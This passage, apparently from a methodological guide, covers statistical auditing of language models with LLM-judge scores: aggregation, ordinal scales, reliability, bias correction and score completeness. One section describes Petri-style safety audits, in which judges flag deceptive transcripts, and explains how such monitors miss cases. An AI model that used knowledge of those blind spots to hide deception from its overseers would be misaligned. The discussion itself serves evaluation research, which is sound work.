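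The expected rating can be one that the model never gives. If the model gives a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 1 and 0.5 to a rating of 5, the expected rating is 3. Averaging also requires treating the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. The median rating avoids that assumption. It is the lowest rating at which the probabilities, added up from the bottom, reach 0.5. In the first example, the median is 4.

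Some interfaces return token probabilities, which an auditor can use to calculate the expected rating directly. This is simple for ratings from 1 to 5, since each is a single digit, but longer numbers can cause errors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an LLM judge that rated the coherence of responses from 0 to 100 and wrote its scores one digit at a time. A program that read only the first token would have read 85 as 8, and every response would have fallen below the study's minimum for coherence without any error message.

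If the interface returns only text, the auditor can run the scorer several times at a higher temperature and combine the ratings. Yamauchi and colleagues compared ways of combining five ratings per response. The figures are correlations with human ratings.

| Rating used | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, always taking the likeliest token | 0.635 | 0.593 |
| Most common of five | 0.647 | 0.625 |
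| Median of five | 0.648 | 0.624 |
| Mean of five | 0.666 | 0.641 |

The mean did best, probably because it can be 4.4 when the ratings are split between 4 and 5. The gain is modest for five times the cost, and both models are now old. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similarly small gain for Jev Score, a specialised scoring model. On 525 ratings of dialogue turns, its most likely level was exactly right 64.6% of the time and its expected level, rounded to a whole number, was exactly right 66.7% of the time, a difference of about 11 ratings.

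Repeated scoring may be the only option for some models. Kimi K2.6, for example, rejects requests that set the temperature to 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). The temperature may not matter much for accuracy. When Li and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 0-to-5 scale, agreement with people stayed between 0.78 and 0.82.

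An auditor can also ask the LLM to write out its probabilities. Wang and Li did this in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) with three LLMs and three sets of texts, such as news sentences that the models had to classify as factual, opinionated or mixed. They estimated how the categories varied between groups, such as left-wing and centrist news outlets, using either the full probabilities or only the likeliest category. The full probabilities gave more accurate estimates in only five of nine comparisons. When they also corrected the estimates with a sample of human labels, the full probabilities did better in all nine. The probabilities contain useful information, but they can be systematically wrong, and recording them more precisely doesn't correct those errors.

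### Combining the parts of a long response

Sovrano's two classifiers score text in short pieces, so he splits long responses into chunks of about 400 tokens. For subjectivity, he uses the highest chunk score as the score for the whole response. If four chunks score 0.1 and a fifth scores 0.9, the response scores 0.9, while the mean is 0.26.

Longer responses can therefore score higher because of their length alone. This is an inference from how a maximum works, not one of Sovrano's findings. Suppose two responses are written in the same style, and every chunk independently has a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1. A response with one chunk then scores 0.9 in 10% of cases, but a response with five chunks does so in 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41% of cases.

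This could produce a false rule. Sovrano found that GPT-4o writes longer explanations of common topics. If these are split into several chunks more often than explanations of uncommon topics, common topics will tend to get higher subjectivity scores even if the tone is the same. An auditor might then conclude that the model is more opinionated about common topics. Comparing only responses with the same number of chunks would expose the mistake.

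For sentiment, Sovrano finds the highest confidence in any chunk for each of the labels positive, negative and neutral, and keeps the largest of the three. The polarity is that confidence if its label is positive, minus that confidence if its label is negative, and 0 if its label is neutral. Suppose a response has five chunks. Four have a confidence of 0.85 for negative and 0.05 for positive, and the last has 0.90 for positive and 0.04 for negative. The polarity is 0.90, although four of the five chunks are negative. Averaging positive minus negative over the chunks would give −0.47.

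This rule also leaves a gap in the scores. If the three confidences in each chunk add up to 1, the largest is at least a third, so the polarity is either 0 or at least a third away from 0. A slight change in a balanced response can therefore move the polarity from 0.4 to −0.4.

An auditor can use the maximum chunk score to check whether a response contains any slanted passage, because one such passage can mislead a reader, and averaging its score with those of neutral passages would hide it. The mean is better for measuring overall tone. Keeping both takes little extra computation, since the classifier has already scored every chunk.

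### What arithmetic the scores allow

The ratings from 1 to 5 are *ordinal scores*: their order is meaningful, but the steps between them need not be equal. A topic rated 4 for controversy is more controversial than one rated 3, but that gap may be larger or smaller than the gap between 2 and 3. Dividing by five to get 0.2, 0.4 and so on doesn't change this. Length is different, because 2,000 characters are twice as many as 1,000.

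A calculation on ordinal scores is safe if its conclusion would stay the same under any relabeling that keeps the levels in order. Averages fail this test. For example, three responses about common topics might get 2, 2 and 5 for oversimplification, and three about uncommon topics might get 3, 3 and 4. The averages are 3 and 3.33, so the model seems to oversimplify uncommon topics more. If the top level were labeled 10 instead of 5, the order would be the same, but the first average would be 4.67 and the conclusion would reverse. The medians would still be 2 and 3.

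Thresholds on input scores pass the test because they depend only on the order of the labels. The condition "positivity > 0.5" separates topics rated 1 or 2 from those rated 3, 4 or 5, and a suitable threshold would separate the same topics under any labels in the same order. This is a good reason to use decision trees and rules built from them, but it applies only to the inputs. A tree usually predicts the average output score of each group of topics, so the labels still matter for an output rated from 1 to 5.

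Distances don't survive relabelling. Suppose that Sovrano's method needs a topic with a positivity of 4 and a controversy of 3, and the table contains only these two:

| Topic | Positivity | Controversy | Distance | Distance if 5 becomes 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The method would use the responses to topic A with the original labels and the responses to topic B with the new ones. Sovrano's check that input and output scores are related also uses distances, so its result depends on the labels.

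Linear coefficients have the same problem. If responses to topics with commonality levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 words long, a straight line fits perfectly, with a slope of 100 words per level. Relabeling the top level as 10 lowers the slope to 40 and R² to 0.8, which makes commonality look like a weaker influence even though the responses haven't changed.

Researchers often treat ratings as equally spaced anyway, and the mean of five ratings did best in the table above. Small departures from equal steps probably do little harm when most topics fall in the middle levels. An auditor can check whether the spacing matters by relabelling the levels in a few ways and refitting the explanation. If commonality is the most important feature with the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 but not with 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, its rank depends on the assumed spacing.

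## Checking the scores and correcting for their errors

*Reliability* is how consistent a score stays when someone repeats the scoring or rewords its instructions. *Validity* is how well a score measures the property it is named after. The Gunning–Fog index is perfectly reliable because it is a fixed formula, but it would be a poor measure of oversimplification. LLM ratings can fall short on both, and even a highly reliable or accurate score can lead an auditor to a false conclusion.

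### Repeating the scoring

Sovrano scored 80 topics with different versions of the scoring prompt. The versions gave exactly the same score in 87.5% of cases and came within one point in 99.8%. But the Spearman correlation between versions, which measures how similarly they rank the topics (1 is an identical ranking), averaged only 0.703.

These figures can all be true if many topics share the same level. Each row of this table compares the scores from two wordings for 80 imaginary topics. The scores match on 70 topics and differ by one point on the other ten, five in each direction.

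| How each wording spreads the 80 topics | Exact agreement | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 at each of the five levels | 87.5% | 0.97 |
| 55 at level 3 and 25 at level 4 | 87.5% | 0.71 |
| 73 at level 3 and 7 at level 4 | 87.5% | 0.22 |

In the last row, each wording puts seven topics at level 4, but only two topics are in both groups. If this feature were controversy, the rule "if controversy is above 3, the response is longer" would apply to mostly different topics depending on the wording. An auditor who looked only at exact agreement would miss this. Sovrano's 0.703 is also an average, and some rankings may be much less stable than others, so the correlation is worth calculating separately for every feature in an important rule.

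Even the same prompt doesn't always produce the same result. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, asked GPT-4o 100 times which of two business models, A or B, was more likely to succeed. The probability it gave to A ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove this variation, which they attribute to hardware and rounding. A was always the more likely answer, so the choice recorded at temperature 0 would have stayed the same, but it could have changed if the two business models had been more closely matched.

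### Wording, role and prestige

Camuffo and colleagues kept the same two business descriptions throughout and changed only the prompt.

| Prompts compared | Shift in the answer (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| "More likely to succeed" and "better written" | 13 |
| Answering as an investor and as the founder | 16 |
| Answering as the founder and as an environmental activist | 85 |
| The original wording and one that turns verbs into nouns | 17 |
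| The original wording and one with synonyms | 3 (could be chance) |
| A famous backer and an unknown one | 13 |

Not all of these shifts are errors. Success and good writing are different qualities, so the answers should differ. The effect of a famous backer is also partly defensible, since a well-known investor's support might help a business succeed. The clearest evidence of unreliability is the 17-point shift from a grammatical change that kept the question's meaning.

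The study used only one pair of texts, so it shows that scores can move this much but not how much they usually do. Sovrano's ratings seem to have been steadier, although a five-level scale hides small shifts. Using one fixed prompt for every text keeps the prompt's wording from creating differences between texts, but names inside the texts still could. A response that cites the World Health Organization might get a better rating than one that attributes the same advice to an unknown clinic. An auditor can test this by swapping the names and scoring both versions.

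Camuffo and colleagues also gave the pair to six LLMs, 20 times each. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose A every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose B 85% of the time. They report an average Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, of only 0.026. But kappa is uninformative when every choice concerns the same pair, and they acknowledge that it strictly applies to distinct items. For example, two copies of one model that each independently chose A 80% of the time would agree in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of cases, exactly the rate expected by chance, so their kappa would be 0. The split between Gemini and Claude is better evidence that the choice of scorer matters.

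For a single label, they recommend three to five wordings, 20 samples of each and two models. Even three wordings would require 120 calls per score. Scoring Sovrano's 4,179 topics for GPT-3.5 Turbo on eleven features would take about 5.5 million calls. Testing 100 of the topics this way would take 132,000 calls and would probably be enough to identify the unstable features.

### Agreement with people

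The usual test of validity is to compare the scores with human ratings. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) advises researchers to decide beforehand how much agreement their analysis needs. People, ideally experts, then rate a subset of the texts using written criteria. The researchers keep this subset out of the prompt's examples and any training data. Rewriting the prompt until the scores match these ratings would also make the agreement look better than it would be on new texts.

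The subset should include enough texts at every score level. If 90% of responses get a 3 for oversimplification, a random sample of 100 will contain only about ten others, and a scorer that always answered 3 would be right about 90% of the time. Fang and colleagues also recommend covering any groups the researcher plans to compare, which in an audit might be responses about common and uncommon topics.

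How much people agree with each other limits how much one can reasonably expect an LLM to agree with them. In Fang and colleagues' example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise rated how specific students' study goals were, and their agreement exceeded 0.85. An LLM might do about as well on a task this clear. For a vaguer property, such as whether an explanation is superficial, even careful people may disagree.

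The size of the errors matters too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, separate errors of one level from errors of two or more. Confusing a 3 with a 4 may only reflect a blurry boundary, but confusing a 1 with a 4 suggests that the scorer has misunderstood the property. To estimate how much of the error comes from ambiguity in the task, they have two more people rate the texts using the LLM's instructions. If these people are one level off for a share H of texts and the LLM is one level off for a share M, then

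share of texts with an ambiguity error = M × H / (H + M)

With H = 20% and M = 30%, the formula gives 12%, and the method attributes the other 18% to the LLM. The split is somewhat arbitrary. If people and the LLM were both one level off for 20% of texts, the formula would still attribute half of the LLM's errors to the LLM, even though the LLM did as well as the people. Comparing H and M directly is easier to interpret.

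### Agreement with other measures

An auditor can also compare a rating with independent measures. A good rating should correlate more strongly with measures of the same property than with measures of different properties. Sovrano's LLM ratings of information overload correlated at 0.604 with length and at 0.476 with the Gunning–Fog index, which makes sense because overload means text that is too long or complex.

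The ratings of framing are harder to interpret. They correlated strongly with subjectivity, as they should, but also at 0.658 with length, slightly more than the ratings of overload did. A slanted text needn't be long. Longer responses may have more room for a slanted passage, or the LLM may treat length itself as a sign of framing. Sovrano also planted behaviours that called for long answers on some topics and slanted answers on an overlapping set, which could explain part of the correlation if he included those responses. Comparing only responses of similar length would help separate these explanations.

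The ratings of oversimplification correlated only weakly with the simpler scores. This doesn't show that the ratings are wrong, because none of the simpler scores measures superficiality. A better comparison would be to have an expert list five points that any adequate explanation of a topic should cover, then count how many the response leaves out.

### When a model scores itself

Sovrano used each audited model to rate both the topics and, without the planted instructions, the responses. The two uses need different checks.

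The topic ratings are supposed to capture the model's own beliefs, so the right test is whether the beliefs it states are the ones that affect its answers, not whether people agree with them. An auditor can at least check whether the model expresses the same belief in other ways, for example by asking it which of two topics is more controversial.

Using the same model to rate both topics and responses creates a risk of circularity. Suppose a model associates nuclear power with controversy. It rates the topic 5/5 for controversy, then rates a neutral answer 4/5 for slanted framing because the answer mentions nuclear power. If this happens with many topics, the table will wrongly show that controversial topics get slanted answers. An LLM judge may also favour text in its own style, a bias that Camuffo and colleagues discuss.

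Sovrano treats the judge's ratings as supplementary and relies on them only where they agree with the simpler scores. He also repeats his main comparison of explanation methods without the judge's ratings. Another safeguard is to have an LLM from a different developer rate the responses. If the relation disappears, it probably came from the first judge. If it remains, it could still come from associations that both models learned from similar training data. A more direct test is to take a neutral passage that would suit either topic, change "nuclear power" to "hydropower", and see whether the framing score changes.

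### Audits that score transcripts

LLM judges now score whole conversations as well as single answers. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is an open-source tool that uses AI agents to test other models in a range of scenarios. LLM judges then score each conversation on several safety-related dimensions and pick out the most concerning transcripts for people to review. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 seeds, which are written instructions describing what to investigate. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and changes to make the tests more realistic.

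*Inspect Petri*, now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and the Red Team of the UK's AI Security Institute, has more than 170 built-in seeds and a judge that uses a consistent rubric. Using the same rubric makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show that people would give the same scores.

Reviewing only the transcripts that the judge flags shows how often its flags are correct, but not how many cases it misses. Suppose a judge flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts for deception and human reviewers confirm 45 of them, so 90% of its flags are correct. If 45 of the other 950 transcripts also contain deception, the judge has found only half of the cases. A random sample of 100 unflagged transcripts would contain about five of the missed cases, enough to reveal the problem.

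A judge's agreement with people on one behaviour is also weak evidence that it will agree with them on another. It might recognize an outright lie as reliably as people do but be much worse at recognizing flattery. To be useful, an agreement figure should therefore be reported with the behaviour, the judge model, and the number of transcripts and human raters. IT Brief Australia reports that Anthropic has linked Petri with Bloom, a tool for assessing specific behaviours in more detail.

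### What errors do to a conclusion

Random errors in an input score make its effect look smaller. Suppose that the polarity of a response rises by 0.50 for each unit of a topic's true positivity, but the positivity scores also contain random error. For this calculation, reliability is the share of the variation in the scores that comes from real differences:

reliability = variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

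A line fitted to the scores has a slope equal to the true slope times the reliability, so a reliability of 0.70 shrinks a true slope of 0.50 to 0.35. This shrinkage is called *attenuation*. If the auditor has two equally good sets of scores with independent errors, the correlation between them estimates the reliability, and dividing 0.35 by 0.70 recovers the true slope. Sovrano's average correlation of 0.703 suggests that attenuation of this size is realistic, although it isn't quite the same quantity because it compares ranks and combines several features.

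The simple formula applies only with one input feature. Suppose commonality has an effect of 0.50 on some output score and controversy has none. The two features have the same spread and a correlation of 0.6, and only the commonality scores contain errors, with a reliability of 0.70. A regression on both features then gives coefficients of 0.30 for commonality and 0.12 for controversy. Controversy's coefficient is above zero because controversy helps predict the part of true commonality that the noisy scores miss. So random error can produce false effects as well as hide real ones, especially in a list with many overlapping features.

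Random errors in a numerical output score usually don't change the slope on average, but they make it less precise. Errors that depend on the input are more dangerous. Suppose responses about common and uncommon topics are equally oversimplified, but the judge rates the common ones 0.3 points higher. The table will then show a false difference of 0.3. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, this difference is about twice its standard error with 100 responses in each group, and about 21 times its standard error with 10,000 in each group. More data therefore makes the auditor more confident in the wrong answer. Rewording the judge's prompt won't reveal the mistake if every version has the same bias.

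A more accurate scorer can do more damage than a less accurate one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of 10,000 patients in which a drug increased the risk of a side effect. The true effect was 1.0 on a logarithmic scale. Three imaginary annotators read the patients' records:

| Annotator's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gets any record wrong 15% of the time, at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
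| Misses 25% of side effects with the drug, 1% without it | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects with the drug, 30% without it | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gave the estimate closest to the truth. Random errors shrank the effect here because the outcome was a yes-or-no label. The other two annotators were almost equally accurate, but one made the drug look much safer than it was and the other made it look more dangerous.

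Yang and Wang found something similar in real data. In a trial with 5,494 American first- and second-graders, a literacy programme had an effect of 0.44 on pupils' social studies essays, as scored by people. When Yang and Wang had eight LLMs score the essays again, the estimated effects were all positive but smaller, ranging from 0.19 to 0.35. Noise may explain some of the shortfall, because noisier scores have a wider spread, which makes the effect look smaller if it is measured in standard deviations. But noise is unlikely to explain all of it, because the largest estimate came from an LLM whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human ones, while the highest correlation was 0.73. When Yang and Wang reanalysed a study of Russian state television, some LLMs' scores reproduced the original finding that officials tend to get credit for good news, while others suggested that officials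 tend to get blamed for bad news.

Overall agreement with people therefore doesn't guarantee a correct conclusion. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, make the same point about using LLMs in place of human participants in experiments. They cite a comparison with 156 published studies in which LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. Hullman and colleagues recommend using human data to correct the estimates instead of assuming that LLM responses are good enough.

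### Correcting output scores with human ratings

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects an average in four steps:

1. Score every response with the LLM.
2. Choose some responses at random, with a known probability for each one, and have people rate them.
3. For each of these responses, subtract the LLM's score from the human rating.
4. Add the average difference to the LLM's average over all the responses.

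Suppose the judge's average score is 3.3 for 2,000 responses about common topics and 3.0 for 2,000 about uncommon ones. People rate 100 responses from each group. On average, their ratings are 0.3 lower than the judge's for the common topics and the same as the judge's for the uncommon ones. Subtracting 0.3 from the judge's average for the common topics makes both averages 3.0, which removes the false difference.

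The auditor could also ignore the LLM and compare the two sets of 100 human ratings, which would be valid but less precise. If human ratings have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error for the gap between the groups is about 0.28. If the differences between the human and LLM ratings have a standard deviation of 0.8, PPI reduces the margin to about 0.22. Getting the same precision from human ratings alone would take about 156 per group. The closer the LLM's ratings are to the human ratings, the fewer human ratings PPI needs to reach a given precision.

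For a regression, Wang and Li apply the same correction to each response. They replace the LLM's score g with

ỹ = g + (S/π) × (y − g)

where y is the human rating, π is the probability of choosing the response for human rating, and S is 1 if people rated it and 0 if they didn't. With π = 0.05, a response that got 4 from the LLM and 3 from a person has a corrected score of 4 + 20 × (3 − 4) = −16. This number is meaningless by itself. The response has to represent about 19 others that nobody rated, and the errors cancel only when the regression averages over many responses.

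*Design-based supervised learning* (DSL) improves g before making this correction. It trains a small model on the human-rated responses to predict a human rating from the LLM's score and other features, such as commonality. If the judge scores only common topics too high, the small model can learn to subtract 0.3 from those scores. Wang and Li divide the texts into five parts and predict the ratings in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that a text's own human rating doesn't influence its prediction.

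This extra step can matter a lot when the LLM's scores are poor. Wang and Li compared how often hate speech occurred on different platforms, using human labels for 300 comments. With the human labels alone, the typical error in their estimates was 5.23 percentage points. PPI had larger errors than the human labels alone for two of the three LLMs, even when it used the LLMs' full probabilities. DSL with the probabilities improved on the human labels alone for all three, with errors between 4.66 and 4.81 points.

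### What the probabilities add

Using the LLM's full probabilities instead of only its most likely category consistently improved Wang and Li's corrected estimates, because probabilities can leave smaller differences from the human labels to correct. Suppose an LLM gives a news sentence a 55% chance of being opinion, and people call 55% of such sentences opinion. If the auditor records the most likely category, opinion, as 1, the average squared difference from the human label is 0.45. If the auditor records 0.55 instead, it is about 0.25, which leaves less error to estimate from the human sample.

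Keeping the probabilities reduced the typical error by 3.4% to 20.8% with PPI, but by only 0.6% to 4.1% with DSL, perhaps because the small model in DSL had already removed some of the same errors. At the sample sizes highlighted in the paper, using probabilities with DSL reduced the number of human labels needed by about 6% to 12% for news sentences and protest reports. For hate speech, the reduction ranged from almost nothing to 5.7%. These savings are modest, but storing the probabilities takes few resources.

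Wang and Li tested only categories. For ratings from 1 to 5, an auditor could use the expected rating as g, which should help for the same reason.

### What the corrections assume

PPI and DSL assume nothing about the LLM's errors, which can be large and systematic, but they require that the auditor chose the human-rated responses at random with known probabilities and that every response had some chance of being chosen. Reviewing only the most concerning transcripts breaks this requirement, because the others have no chance of being chosen. Oversampling rare levels is fine as long as the auditor records the probabilities.

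The corrections also treat the human ratings as the truth. If people and the LLM both mistake confident writing for accuracy, the corrected estimates will contain the same mistake. Neither method can correct for a feature that nobody scored.

Correcting an input score takes more care than correcting an output score. A regression multiplies input scores by themselves, so inserting a corrected score of −16 would ruin the fit. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, describe a form of DSL that avoids this problem. It calculates each text's contribution to the regression equations using the predicted score. For texts with a human label, it calculates the contribution again using that label and adds the difference, divided by the text's probability of being sampled for labelling. This correction makes sense only if the input score is meant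 to match human judgement, not if it is meant to capture the model's own beliefs.

A single extreme value like −16 can also easily produce a false pattern when a method searches for rules. It's safer to find the rules using the ordinary scores and then test each one with PPI. For the rule "if a topic is uncommon, the response is oversimplified", the auditor would compare the corrected averages for uncommon and common topics, using human ratings that weren't used to find the rule.

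### Combining several imperfect raters

Egami and Shin also propose a method that needs no human ratings. It uses at least three imperfect raters, which could be LLMs from different developers. The simplest case is a yes-or-no property, such as whether a response is slanted.

The raters' patterns of agreement contain enough information to measure their errors, even when the right answers are unknown. Three raters can produce eight patterns of yes and no. The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so seven of them are independent, which matches the number of unknowns: how common slanted responses are, how often each rater recognizes one, and how often each rater wrongly calls a neutral response slanted. With two raters, there would be only three independent shares for five unknowns.

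Once the auditor has estimated these rates, a rater's answer X (1 for yes, 0 for no) becomes

M = (X − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

For a rater with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, M is 1.14 for a yes and −0.29 for a no. Apart from rounding, the average of M is 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1 for slanted responses and 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0 for neutral ones. M is therefore correct on average, but never for a single response.

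The estimated rates will be slightly wrong, so Egami and Shin combine the three raters in a way that reduces the damage:

H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

Suppose errors in the rates make each M average 1.05 instead of 1 for slanted responses. Then H averages 3 × 1.05² − 2 × 1.05³ = 0.992, so a 5% error becomes an error of less than 1%. The auditor can then use H in the regression in place of the unknown true label, again by adjusting each text's contribution to the equations.

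The method requires every rater to do better or worse than guessing, and the auditor must know that at least one does better. Without that knowledge, the data would fit equally well if "slanted" and "neutral" were swapped. The most demanding assumption is that the raters' errors are independent given the true label and the observed features of the text. The assumption allows all the raters to find long responses difficult, for example, if length is one of those features. Egami and Shin suggest including an embedding, a detailed numerical representation of the text, among the features to capture more of these shared difficulties.

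LLMs with similar training data could easily violate this assumption. If three of them rate dry humour as hostile and the embedding doesn't capture the humour, the method will treat their shared error as correct. Egami and Shin report that their method still worked well in a test on real data where the errors were only approximately independent. They also offer a statistical test that compares the results from different combinations of raters, but it needs at least four raters. Even a small random sample of human ratings would be a useful check, because it might include responses that every LLM rates as slanted and people don't.

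## Measuring what the scores leave out

Scores can be accurate and still leave out something that a response depends on. Checking them against human ratings doesn't reveal the omission, because a person rating how controversial a topic is rates only that. But a missing feature usually leaves traces in the data, which an auditor can use to estimate how much the scores miss.

The clearest sign that the scores leave something out is a difference in how the model answers about two topics with the same scores. If it writes a short answer about one and a long answer about the other, either chance or something outside the scores caused the difference.

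### Splitting the variance

Call all the prompts with the same input scores a *cell*. An output score varies for three reasons:

1. Different cells have different averages. The input scores explain this part.
2. Different prompts in the same cell have different averages. This part is lost in abstraction.
3. The same prompt gets different results on different runs. This part is sampling noise, including any randomness in the scorer.

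The three variances add up to the total:

Var(v) = Var(E[v | u]) + E[Var(E[v | x] | u)] + E[Var(v | x)]

Here v is the output score, u is the list of input scores, x is the full prompt, and E[v | u] is the average of v over all prompts with the input scores u.

This limits how well any surrogate can do. A surrogate makes one prediction g for the whole cell, so its average squared error there is

variance within the cell + (average of the cell − g)²

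The best choice of g is the cell's average, which makes the second term 0. No choice of g changes the first term. So

highest possible R² = variance between cells / total variance

This ceiling is the same for a straight line, a thousand rules or a neural network, as long as the scores are its only input.

Suppose that a model's answers are 200 words long by default. It adds 200 words if the topic is common and 400 words if the prompt asks for advice, but the auditor has scored only commonality. Eight prompts give these lengths, in hundreds of words:

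| | Doesn't ask for advice | Asks for advice |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommon topic | 2, 2 | 6, 6 |
| Common topic | 4, 4 | 8, 8 |

The average length and the total variance are both 5. The uncommon cell averages 4 and the common cell averages 6, so the variance between cells is 1. The ceiling is therefore 1/5 = 0.20. The model is deterministic, but the other 80% of the variance comes from a feature nobody scored.

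A surrogate with an R² of 0.19 would capture nearly everything that commonality can explain here, even though the value looks low. A more powerful explanation method would therefore add little, while also scoring whether the prompt asks for advice would raise the ceiling to 1. If the lengths also varied from run to run with a variance of 1, the total variance would be 6 and the ceiling for commonality alone would fall to 0.17. Even someone who knew everything about the prompts could then reach an R² of only 5/6, or 0.83.

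The ceiling also depends on which prompts are in the table, even if the model and the scores stay the same. If only a tenth of the prompts on each topic asked for advice, the variance lost in abstraction would be 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 1.44 instead of 4, and the ceiling would rise to 1/2.44 = 0.41.

Even when the ceiling is high, an effect can be attributed to the wrong feature, as in the crime example. If every prompt about a common topic asked for advice and no other prompt did, commonality would predict the lengths perfectly, but it would seem to add 600 words when it really adds 200.

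### Information that no explainer can recover

Information theory gives a more general version of this limit. The *mutual information* I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. According to a standard theorem, the *data-processing inequality*, processing can't add information:

I(g(u); v) ≤ I(u; v) ≤ I(x; v)

In the example, the four lengths are equally likely, so knowing the full prompt gives 2 bits of information about the length. Knowing only the commonality narrows it to two equally likely lengths, which gives 1 bit. No surrogate that uses only commonality can recover the other bit. The scores keep half of the information but explain only a fifth of the variance, because the missing bit separates lengths 400 words apart.

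The two inequalities correspond to different problems. If g(u) has less information about v than u has, the surrogate is losing information and a better one would help, as when a straight line missed a style that alternated between levels of interdisciplinarity. If u has less information about v than x has, only new or finer scores will help. The scores are complete for an output if I(u; v) = I(x; v), which means that someone who knows a prompt's scores can't predict the output any better by also reading the prompt.

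Sovrano's eleven scores, with five levels each, have 5¹¹ = 48,828,125 possible combinations, so they can hold at most 25.5 bits. The real amount is lower because some levels are more common than others and the features overlap. His largest table, for Llama 3.1 8B, has 10,544 topics, which take only 13.4 bits to tell apart, so the scores have enough capacity to give every topic its own combination. Serial numbers could also distinguish every topic, but they wouldn't explain anything. Capacity limits how many distinctions the scores can make, but doesn't determine whether those distinctions are the right ones.

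One practical problem is that the largest table has more than 4,600 cells for each topic. If the topics were spread evenly and independently, only about one pair in the whole table would share a cell on average. Real topics cluster, so more pairs probably do, but they will mostly have ordinary combinations of scores and may not represent the rest. An auditor also can't calculate the ceiling by treating every occupied cell as complete. A cell with one topic has no variance, so a table with no shared cells would always appear to have a ceiling of 1.

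One solution is to use fewer features. If a rule uses only commonality and positivity, there are 25 cells, which average about 420 topics each in the largest table. That is usually enough to estimate the variance within the cells, which gives the ceiling for those two features and lets an auditor see how much the rule leaves unexplained.

Another solution is to use near-collisions, which are pairs of topics whose feature scores almost match. For two prompts drawn at random from the same cell, half the average squared difference between their output scores equals the variance within the cell. An auditor can calculate this quantity for pairs of topics at various distances, then extrapolate to a distance of 0. (Geostatisticians do the same with measurements from nearby places, and call the value at distance 0 the nugget.) Subtracting half the average squared difference between repeated runs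 of the same prompt from this value leaves the variance due to what was lost in abstraction. But with eleven features, even the nearest topics may differ by several levels, so the extrapolation can be rough.

### Comparing the scores with the full text

It is usually more practical to train two predictors of the same output score, one that sees the input scores and one that reads the prompt. If the scores are complete, reading the prompt should give no advantage. The procedure is:

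1. Set aside some of the prompts for testing.
2. Train a flexible model, such as a random forest, to predict the output score from the input scores.
3. Train another model to predict it from the text of the prompt.
4. Compare their R² on the prompts set aside.
5. Run those prompts through the audited model a second time. The correlation between the output scores of the two runs estimates the highest R² that any predictor could reach.

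Suppose a predictor using the scores has an R² of 0.35, one using the text has an R² of 0.60, and the correlation between runs is 0.90. About 0.10 of the variance is noise. The text predictor explains 0.25 more than the score predictor, which is good evidence that the scores are missing a feature. The remaining 0.30 is systematic, but neither predictor explains it. Turning the text into scores may also lose some of the information behind that 0.30, so the gap between the two predictors can understate the loss.

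Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, turned a similar comparison into a single number for classifiers:

completeness = (accuracy using the concepts − chance accuracy) / (accuracy of the full classifier − chance accuracy)

If a classifier is 90% accurate on two equally common categories and the best accuracy achievable from the concepts alone is 80%, completeness is (80 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 0.75. For a numerical output score, a natural equivalent is the R² from the scores divided by the R² from the text. With perfect predictors, the example about advice would get 0.20 with or without noise, because noise lowers both R² values by the same proportion.

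Real predictors aren't perfect, and a text predictor needs more data because it has to learn which parts of the text matter. If it does no better than a predictor that uses the scores, the scores may be complete or the text predictor may be weak. If it does clearly better, that is stronger evidence that the scores left something out, provided that the score predictor was flexible enough. Text Bottleneck Models nearly matched a fine-tuned model on sentiment but fell 20 points behind on fake news, so their features probably lost much more information about fake news, although the linear model that combined them may explain part of the gap.

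When the text wins, the auditor needs another feature, and it is easy to find a spurious one by searching the same data repeatedly. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, reduce this risk by splitting the data. Their method removes one feature from a short list and has an LLM propose replacements based on a random half of the texts. The other half decides whether the replacement stays. In the simplest version, the probability of accepting it is

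min(1, probability of the held-out labels with the new feature / their probability with the old one)

A feature that makes the held-out labels half as probable still has a 50% chance of being accepted, which keeps the search from settling too early. The method produces many lists of features instead of one, and the auditor can be more confident in a feature that appears in all of them than in one that appears in a tenth.

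### A large test of scores against text

ADeLe, a set of test questions each scored for the abilities it demands, provides a large-scale comparison of this kind. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used the scores to predict whether an LLM would answer each question correctly. *Nature* published a version of the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, but the figures here are from the preprint.

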